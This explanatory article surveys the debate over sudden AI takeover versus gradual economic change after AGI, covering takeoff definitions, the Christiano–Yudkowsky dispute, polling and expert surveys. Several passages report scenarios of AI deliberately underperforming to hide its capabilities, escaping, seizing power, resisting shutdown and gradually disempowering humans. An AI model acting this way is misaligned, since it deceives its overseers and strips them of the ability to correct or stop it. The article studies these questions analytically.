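# Sudden AI takeover or gradual economic change after AGI: why people expect the first, and the arguments on each side

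## What "sudden takeover" and "gradual change" each claim

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work a skilled human can. Researchers, economists and forecasters disagree about what would happen after it arrives. In one common picture, an AI system far more capable than people seizes control of the world within days or months, and few people see it coming. In another, AGI spreads through the economy over decades, much like electricity and computers did, as firms adopt it piece by piece, wages and prices adjust, and governments write rules.

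"Sudden takeover" and "gradual change" each combine several claims about how fast the technology improves, how fast the economy responds, how fast humans lose control, if they lose it at all, and how much warning they get. Some of the best-known positions in the debate take claims from both, so evidence for one does not necessarily count against the other, though people often treat it that way.

### The main terms

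Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes scoring AI systems from 0% to 100% with the cognitive test batteries that psychologists use on people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and "fast" and "slow" describe how long it lasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave takeoff its classic definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the research group AI Impacts, he called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries.

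The start and end of that period are hard to define. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, notes that the people who expect AGI soonest tend to mean something milder by it, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer than it would on a stricter definition. She prefers to measure takeoff by its effect on physical technology. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who now improve batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would then bring. On the fast view, AI first improves itself to a vastly superhuman level within months, and inventions that would have taken humans centuries then take months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI has to automate the physical industry behind its own hardware before the feedback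 gets going, so the world becomes unrecognisable over a period of years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt that AI threatens human survival expect no takeoff at all, with AI speeding up research modestly or merely keeping it from stagnating. The everyday idea of gradual economic change is much closer to this view than to what specialists call a slow takeoff.

An AI takeover means that AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. It is one form of loss of control, which covers any state in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems, or the institutions that run on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and notes that proposed scenarios differ in how quickly they unfold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI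 Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts as loss of control both cases where humans passively cede control and cases where AI systems actively undermine it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption could make humans lose control without any AI gaining it.

Official definitions of "loss of control" also differ. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that loss of control is not necessarily irreversible under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but has no clear path back under the definition in the 2025 edition of the international report. Their own scheme ranks events by severity and persistence, from deviations that are fairly easy to contain up to "strict" loss of control, a label they reserve for outcomes as bad and as permanent as human extinction.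 They left out gradual loss of control through the slow erosion of human influence because they judged its nature too uncertain.

### Fast progress without a jump

A discontinuity is a jump well above the previous trend. Progress can be very fast without a discontinuity if the trend itself is steep. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives world output over the past 10,000 years as an example. World output fits a hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate keeps rising. The Industrial Revolution looks like an explosion on the scale of millennia, but it lies on that curve.

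The essay's historical cases suggest when technology advances in sudden jumps. Early guns were worse than crossbows, and guns overtook older weapons gradually as the arquebus, the musket and the rifle each improved on the last. Heavier-than-air flight came abruptly. Few people were working on it, which let the Wright brothers make several breakthroughs in a row, and the step from a glider to a powered aircraft is small. Nuclear weapons also came abruptly, because a chain reaction needs many breakthroughs at once, and a project missing just one of them has no bomb, however much money it has spent.

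AI can hardly repeat the aircraft case, since anyone who expects AGI to be hugely valuable should also expect many people to be working on it. Anyone arguing for a discontinuity therefore has to show that AI resembles the bomb, in that extra effort achieves little below some threshold and a great deal above it.

A smooth trend can feel like a jump to the people living through it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. A third-tier journal publishes a paper about it in the year its IQ rises from 5 to 15, but everything in society changes in the year it rises from 66 to 200, even though the rate of progress is the same.

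### What "slow takeoff" means in numbers

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining slow takeoff by an economic statistic instead of the vague endpoints. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

At a constant growth rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 3% a year, roughly the recent pace of the world economy, doubling takes about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. World output has never grown at anything close to 19% a year, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth on record. On Bostrom's scale it would count as moderate.

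A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be even more unusual. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found such times only before 3000 BC, in the millennia when farming spread, and economic figures for that era are rough reconstructions.

A takeoff that passes Christiano's test can nevertheless look abrupt, as the post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows with simple arithmetic. Suppose AI output adds to human output, and AI output triples every year while human output stays level. Total output first doubles within a single year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. The run-up looks like this, with human output set at 100:

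| Years before the one-year doubling begins | AI output | Total output | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 101 | 2% |
| 3 | 4 | 104 | 7% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 20% |
| 1 | 33 | 133 | 50% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles over the four years, and ordinary growth in the human part would push it past double, so the path narrowly qualifies as slow. Yet AI adds only 2% to output in the first of those years, and four years later the economy is doubling annually. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, total output would grow by only about half in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast.

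The label is misleading in another way, as *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues. Christiano's definition describes a smooth takeoff, which may well finish sooner in calendar time than an abrupt one. AI somewhat short of human level can speed up research, which brings the later milestones closer.

### Which comes first, economic upheaval or the ability to take over

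Christiano's main opponent on this point is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects superhuman AI to destroy humanity. When the two debated takeoff in late 2021, they agreed that AI would eventually become powerful enough to overwhelm human institutions, but disagreed about what the world would look like just before that.

Christiano expects AI to have transformed the economy before any AI is capable of taking over the world. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he reasons that if engineers can build something at a given date, they could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that version would still have been worth a lot. An AI capable of taking over the world should therefore have weaker but very lucrative predecessors, which companies will have put to work. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

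Yudkowsky expects the economy to look fairly normal until the end, partly because the obstacles that hold back ordinary products would not hold back a hostile AI. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years, but an AI would not need their approval to seize power. Yudkowsky has seriously suggested that the world might end before ordinary people can buy self-driving cars. An AI might also hide its abilities if it expected people to switch it off once they knew how capable it was. Its best course would then be to underperform until it could win, and growth statistics would show nothing unusual in the meantime.

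Yudkowsky also thinks intelligence has a threshold, and his favourite evidence is the gap between chimpanzees and humans. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve those abilities. AI companies do select for usefulness, he argued, so they would make such gains along the way. Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees lack generality, and that brains evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals proved general enough to build nuclear plants.

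Christiano's reply greatly weakens the chimpanzee comparison, but it does not establish that events would happen in the order he expects. That order requires a period, long enough for companies to deploy the technology widely, in which AI is useful enough to double world output in four years but still too weak to take over. Smooth progress makes such a period likely but does not determine how long it would last. AI could become able to take over while firms were still running pilot projects and regulators were still holding hearings. Ordinary growth figures cannot show in advance which view is right, because Yudkowsky expects them right up to the end, and in the table above a takeoff that meets Christiano's definition also begins with a year in which AI adds 2%.

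Whether upheaval or the ability to take over comes first affects how people should prepare. If upheaval comes first, governments can see that something enormous is under way, and researchers can test systems slightly below human level and learn from their failures, although the outcome then depends on political and commercial competition. If the ability to take over comes first, safety methods have to work without that trial and error, and whoever builds the first such system would largely decide how carefully to proceed.

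### Four separate questions

The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* separates how quickly AI improves around human level from how quickly its impact on the world grows. The dispute over takeover involves two further matters, control and warning, and it becomes easier to follow with all four questions apart:

- How fast does AI capability rise from human-level to far beyond it?
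- How fast do output, employment and physical technology change?
- How fast does control pass out of human hands, if it does?
- How much of this can people see beforehand?

The answers influence one another. In the framework the slides describe, more capable AI automates more tasks, the economic gains attract investment, and the investment pays for more capable AI. But one answer does not determine the others. "Sudden takeover" is a claim about control and warning, usually based on a fast rise in capability, and it is compatible with almost any economic history beforehand. "Gradual economic change" is a claim about the economy and does not specify who ends up in control. Both claims could be true, if ten years of ordinary adoption ended in a seizure of power, or both false, if the economy grew explosively and humans kept control of it.

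In Yudkowsky's scenario, AI capabilities grow quickly and the takeover is sudden. An AI system hides what it can do while companies earn modest sums from weaker versions, and then it builds a weapon that nobody can counter. World output might have grown by 3% in the year before the takeover.

AI capabilities can also grow quickly while the economy changes slowly. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) think the explosion in capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening, but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years. They find 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, and point out that growth of 4.7% a year would still make a country twice as rich in 15 years. Growth of 16.6% would make it ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. They have bet that US output per person will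 grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. Their argument is about output, so a reader could accept all of it and still worry about a takeover.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models explosive growth under human control. In its "extreme" scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP growth rises to 15% a year, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The model contains no takeover, so it illustrates how much upheaval is possible without one, but it doesn't estimate how likely humans are to stay in control. Growth of 15% a year doubles output in about five years, so even if the whole world grew that fast, it would fall short of a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense.

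Gradual change can also end with humans losing control, and Christiano himself has described a version of this. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* recounts his scenario, in which AI systems somewhat misaligned with human interests acquire more and more power, and society drifts towards whatever those systems can measure. No single system suddenly becomes far more capable and takes over. Ministries and banks might, for example, hand over decisions on loans, hiring and procurement one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until no official could check or reverse them. Researchers call a broader form of this process gradual disempowerment. Every step could be public knowledge, and economic growth might stay in single digits throughout.

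## What the public and specialists say they expect

Opinion polls only partly support the idea that most people expect a sudden AI takeover. A large majority of Americans say they worry that AI could threaten human survival, but far fewer call extinction likely, and fewer still mention AI when they make their own list of dangers to humanity. Large majorities do expect job losses. Specialists disagree with one another, and their answers depend a good deal on where they work.

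### Worry in the polls of 2026

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the Associated Press story on the poll, adds that 27% chose "about right". About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Someone who expects a decade of layoffs and someone who expects a sudden AI takeover could both answer "too fast", so these answers about pace and priorities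 don't show which outcome people expect.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, comes closer to the subject. It asked a national sample of adults: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which together make the widely quoted 73%. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

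The phrase "could potentially" lets people express concern about a threat they think unlikely. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% might reasonably be very concerned, since the outcome would be so bad. The question also doesn't specify how the threat would arise, so it covers both a terrorist who designs a virus with AI's help and an AI that seizes power. When the same pollsters asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. The second category includes a takeover, but also many lesser accidents.

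News coverage may have raised these numbers. Quinnipiac's interviews followed a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published twelve days earlier, found most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But negative views of AI already outnumbered positive ones before September. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of 1,320 to 3,488 adults from March to October 2026 and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the largest, which the Pew Research Center conducted in June, 52% felt more concerned than excited about AI, 9% felt more excited than concerned, and 37% took the middle option. When Pew first asked in 2021, the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one. An Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults in October found that 17% thought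 AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good".

Those general attitudes cannot show which future people have in mind. Roser reads the 73% in Quinnipiac's poll as a sign that most Americans believe there is a risk to human survival. That reading is fair, but believing that a risk exists is much weaker than expecting the event to happen.

Roser included only surveys that recruit people at random, because panels that anyone can join sometimes give absurd results. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew asked a random sample the same question, and 3% agreed. Several of the more detailed studies of AI risk, including YouGov's, use panels that anyone can join, so their exact percentages are less reliable.

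### From worry to expectation

In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 19% said they were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, pointed out that people could take "concerned" to mean how probable they thought the outcome was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. In April 2023 it asked 2,444 American adults about these separately. In that survey, 72% said that in daily life they worried only a little, or not at all, about the negative effects of AI. Most also thought extinction from AI unlikely within 10 or 50 years, although 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people.

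In the same survey, 42% chose nuclear war as the most likely cause of human extinction, making it the top answer. AI came last of the five specific threats listed, behind climate change, asteroids and pandemics.

Later surveys tried other approaches. In the summer of 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down, with no list to choose from, the three things most likely to wipe out humanity in the next 100 years. For YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 American adults picked up to three causes from a list. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters that ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026 and asked about likelihood again. The answers look very different side by side:

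| What people said | Place and date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | US, September 2026 | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | US, 2023 | 46% | YouGov |
| Extinction because of AI is likely | US voters, mid-2026 | 27% | Jain |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | US, April 2023 | 22% | Rethink Priorities |
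| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction, chosen from a list | US, August 2025 | 16% | YouGov |
| AI is among the three likeliest causes, with no list | Britain, summer 2024 | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | US, April 2023 | 9% | Rethink Priorities |
| AI is the single likeliest cause of extinction | US, April 2023 | 4% | Rethink Priorities |

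The rows differ in year, country and sampling as well as wording, so the drop from 73% to 4% doesn't measure the effect of wording alone. Some pairs are more comparable. For example, 9% of British adults named AI unprompted, compared with about 17% in a British YouGov poll that listed it. Rethink Priorities guesses that the gap arises either because the idea rarely occurs to people but seems plausible once mentioned, or because people think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

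The ranking questions can also make people seem less worried than they are, because someone who gives AI a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity might still rank nuclear war first. In an earlier American survey by the same organisation, the median respondent put the chance of AI causing extinction before 2100 at about 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%.

Concern has grown since 2023, but unevenly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among American liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Part of the gap between YouGov's 46% and Quinnipiac's 73% is therefore probably a real change in opinion, and the looser wording may account for much of the rest.

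Even people who call extinction likely rarely treat it as an urgent political issue. In the poll that Jain describes, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. They may think nothing can be done, or they may have answered "likely" casually to a strange question, and it is hard to tell which from a poll.

### Sudden and gradual harm

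Hardly any of these questions separate a sudden loss of control from a slow one. *Study Report*, by Travis M. on the website Clearer Thinking, comes closest. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated 16 concerns about AI on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely" concerned. One item was superintelligence, defined as AI that far surpasses humans in every domain and gains the power to shape civilisation. Another was ceding more and more control to AI systems, until people have less say over decisions and the future.

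Participants were somewhat more worried about the gradual version. Ceding control ranked seventh among their concerns and superintelligence thirteenth, while misinformation came first, followed by scams, authoritarian control and job losses. These ranks may exaggerate the difference in concern, since many neighbouring items were too close to separate statistically, and participants were on average more than "somewhat concerned" about both. The superintelligence item also does not specify a speed, so a person could rate it highly while imagining a change that takes fifty years. The study is still useful because it asked the same people about something like both scenarios.

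Half the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the other half also read a longer description with examples. For superintelligence, the longer description included a billion cooperating AIs and the possible end of all life on Earth. Across the 16 concerns, participants who read the longer descriptions were on average 0.14 points more concerned on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

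One older study did ask about takeover. In June 2023, the psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 American residents, and Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that most of them disagreed with the statement "I worry that AI will take over the world". Their answers predate most of the events that have since shaped opinion. Some participants had also just spent at least ten minutes talking to a chatbot, which may have made takeover seem less threatening.

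In the 2025 YouGov survey, 62% expected AI to destroy more American jobs than it creates, and 7% expected the reverse. In a Bentley University and Gallup survey reported by Semafor, nearly eight in ten expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, and only 6% expected it to add any. No survey question has found a comparable majority who think extinction or takeover will probably happen. The public's main expectation is therefore economic, though gloomier than the orderly adjustment that many economists describe. People who expect job losses can also worry about a later takeover.

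### Present harms against distant catastrophe

Some critics of extinction warnings argue that the warnings distract people from harms AI already causes. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* summarises three online experiments in which the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, some read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about benefits.

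The catastrophe headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but participants still worried much more about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses, and that concern persisted. This 2025 result is evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines can make extinction people's main fear. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of films, podcasts and news reports, or of the incidents of 2026. It is also consistent with people worrying most about harms they consider certain, whatever they believe about remote ones.

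Polls about technology in general show a similar order of concern. YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, while 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents to find out which would move people to act. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations and want public pressure for regulation, so they measured how persuasive the messages were. A message about extinction can fail because people disbelieve it, or because they believe it and would rather not think about it. The explanation the researchers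 favour is closer to the second. They also note that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

Their survey work is more informative about how much AI is on people's minds. In June 2025 they questioned about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Together with the 6% of American voters in Jain's poll, this suggests that the fear of takeover is widespread but shallow. People readily express it when an interviewer mentions it, but most also have many more familiar worries.

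### How specialists divide

AI researchers disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who considers it effectively zero. To find out why such estimates differ, Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 replies. The survey defined AGI strictly, as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

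Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in the first regard AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. Those in the second regard advanced AI as an agent that may resist control, and they expect it to develop drives towards self-preservation and power. The clusters overlap with profession, as the average ratings show on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

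| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives towards self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
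| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The three groups nearly agree about self-preservation but differ far more on whether an off switch would always work and whether the danger is overstated. The dispute therefore seems to be more about whether humans could still stop advanced AI than about what goals it will have.

Industry and academic respondents did not simply dismiss the risks, either. Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that those risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because someone can think the danger is smaller than the warnings suggest but still large enough to study.

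Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas, including instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such ideas. Field concludes that explaining the concepts more clearly would help the debate. But people's level of concern could instead affect how familiar they are with the ideas, since people who find the subject implausible have little reason to read about it, and people who already fear a takeover are more likely to become safety researchers. The safety researchers also knew somewhat less than their colleagues about standard machine-learning methods.

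The sample is small and probably unrepresentative. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. The safety researchers' averages in the table are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that just seven of them rated the statements. The direction of the gap between professions is believable, but its size is uncertain.

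In a much larger survey, AI Impacts questioned thousands of NeurIPS authors. By Field's account, roughly 40% gave catastrophic outcomes a chance above 10%, while the majority put it at 10% or below. A catastrophe in such a survey need not be sudden or involve a takeover.

Safety specialists also disagree among themselves about what form a catastrophe would take. They mention takeover by a misaligned system most often, but some reject the assumptions behind it, and others worry more about deliberate misuse, extreme inequality or a collapse of trust in banks, courts and other institutions. Some have thought the change from ordinary life to runaway superhuman AI could take less than a month, and others have expected it to take between several months and a couple of years.

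Economists such as Moll and Imas usually forecast economic output rather than who stays in control, so a newspaper that contrasts "economists" with "AI researchers" is often comparing answers to different questions.

### How far to trust the forecasters

Since specialists are so divided, it helps to look at how earlier forecasts turned out. Williams (2026) recalls in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They made this forecast in a 2022 tournament, and AI reached that standard in July 2025. By contrast, he thinks a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the following five years has held up surprisingly well. Kokotajlo later led the writing of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress.

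One missed forecast proves little, because events given a 2.3% chance should happen about once in every 43 such predictions. Repeated misses in the same direction are more serious. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he also underestimated it by a wide margin. He had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September.

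This record weakens any argument that there is no need to prepare for something because good forecasters think it unlikely. It also casts doubt on some of the answers in Field's survey, where 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about and only 27% thought existing machine-learning methods could produce it. Williams notes that by November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI, Claude, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Several forecasters revised their expectations after new measurements of AI research that same month.

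People who predicted fast progress have earned some deference about what AI systems will soon be able to do, but their successes are less independent than they seem. Scores on mathematics, coding and science tests tend to rise together, so a forecaster who made one correct judgement about the general trend gets credit for many correct predictions. Company leaders also have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress, and they will look wise if it happens, whatever their reasons were.

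Williams also distinguishes the direction of AI progress from its speed. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" in which AI soon automates its own development, quickly becomes far more capable than any human, and transforms the world within a few years. He leans towards scepticism, partly because extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but he argues that the best sceptical arguments concern only how fast and how far each step would go. If he is right, many sceptics and enthusiasts agree about where AI is heading but disagree about whether it will take years or decades to get there.

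Skill at forecasting AI benchmark scores does not automatically carry over to forecasting what follows. Benchmark results arrive within months, so forecasters can regularly learn from their mistakes. Nobody has had that kind of practice predicting how a superhuman AI would behave, whether people could stop it, or how quickly hospitals, courts and factories would reorganise around it. Neither the superforecasters nor the lab leaders have a track record on those questions, so their arguments have to be judged on their merits.

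## Why a sudden takeover is the easier outcome to imagine

A sudden takeover makes a good story, with a villain and a climax, and writers have told versions of it for about a century. Gradual economic change gives people no comparable scene to picture. Psychologists have found habits of judgement that could make a takeover seem likelier than the evidence warrants, and others that make rapid change of any kind seem less likely than it is. They have tested few of these habits on beliefs about AI.

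### How the theory developed

Alan Turing warned in 1951 that machines might come to think more intelligently than people. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes his view that humanity would feel "greatly humbled" even if it could still switch the machines off. To explain how machines could surpass people, the statistician I. J. Good reasoned in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that a machine skilled enough at design could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow.

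I. J. Good's paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) contains the famous version of the argument. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would far surpass humans at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design still better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought one would probably exist before 2000, but none did.

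Good was hopeful at first. The documentary maker Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that Good opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, Good suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over.

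The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known name, the singularity, and associated it with sudden change. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The old rules might then vanish "in the blink of an eye". He admitted that he had only analogies for what would follow, chiefly the rise of humankind. He also expected automation to replace increasingly high-level jobs beforehand, so his paper describes economic upheaval as well as a sudden break.

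Some accounts trace the idea of the singularity to the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recorded a remark of his that mentions only accelerating technological progress, and Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. But O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, credits him with the idea that machines would improve their own design and quickly become superhuman.

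*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the blog posts in which Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in late 2008 over whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". Yudkowsky thought a single AI might go from unnoticed to unstoppable within weeks. Hanson, an economist, replied that software improves through a great many separate innovations, so one small project could hardly outpace the rest of the world. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, called the wider debate disappointing because so few people had changed their minds. She had collected the arguments for a sudden jump and did not yet find any of them very compelling.

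Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the scenario to a much larger audience. In an academic journal review, Brundage (2015) judged the book clearer and more rigorous than earlier work, and O'Sullivan describes it as required reading in Silicon Valley. In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for general readers. Its middle part follows a fictional AI called Sable from its escape to the end of humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as one illustration and expect real events to differ in detail.

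### Machine uprisings in fiction and the "Scary Robots" survey

Fiction depicted machines rebelling before theorists explained how it might happen. The word "robot" first appeared in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which robots rise against humanity (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025, *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*). Later films about dangerous machines include *2001: A Space Odyssey*, with its murderous ship's computer HAL 9000, and then *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina*. Theory and fiction also influenced each other. Vinge thought science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the singularity's effect, because they could no longer see past it when they tried to imagine the future.

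In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal measured how familiar such stories were in Britain a few years before ChatGPT. They surveyed 1,078 people and showed eight statements, four meant as hopes and four as fears, to those who had heard of AI. Respondents said which ones they had come across in the media or in conversation. They then rated each statement from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and again for how likely it was to come true. The table counts scores of 1 to 3 as "concerned" or "unlikely" and scores of 8 to 10 as "likely".

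| What AI might do | Had heard it | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make people over-reliant and replace them in jobs and relationships (Obsolescence) | 55% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Make daily life easier (Ease) | 53% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Let computers become more powerful than people (Uprising) | 44% | 45% | 30% | 16% |
| Strengthen the country's military (Dominance) | 30% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
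| Become so pleasing that people prefer it to human company (Alienation) | 20% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Let people live forever (Immortality) | 19% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Be the perfect friend (Gratification) | 16% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Make people more machine than human (Inhumanity) | 13% | 38% | 12% | 30% |

In the survey by Cave and colleagues, the idea of an AI uprising was well known, but more people had heard that AI would replace them, and more believed it. The uprising statement was worded "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us". It mentions neither a rebellion nor a date, so someone who pictured a slow shift of power to computers could have agreed with it. The replacement statement is also flawed because, as Cave and colleagues acknowledge, it combines losing jobs with losing relationships.

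The survey provides little direct evidence that people got the idea from films. When 622 respondents described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots but only 14 people mentioned fiction. People with less education and income were less likely than others to have heard of the uprising (39% compared with 47%), which surprised Cave and colleagues because British tabloids often illustrate AI stories with the Terminator. Films may still shape what people imagine, even if few people mention them in a one-sentence definition of AI.

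### Vivid events and detailed stories

People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call availability. In a 1973 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 152 people about five consonants, including K and R, that appear more often as the third letter of an English word than as the first. Of them, 105 thought the first position was more common for most of the letters. Words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K as the third letter, such as "make".

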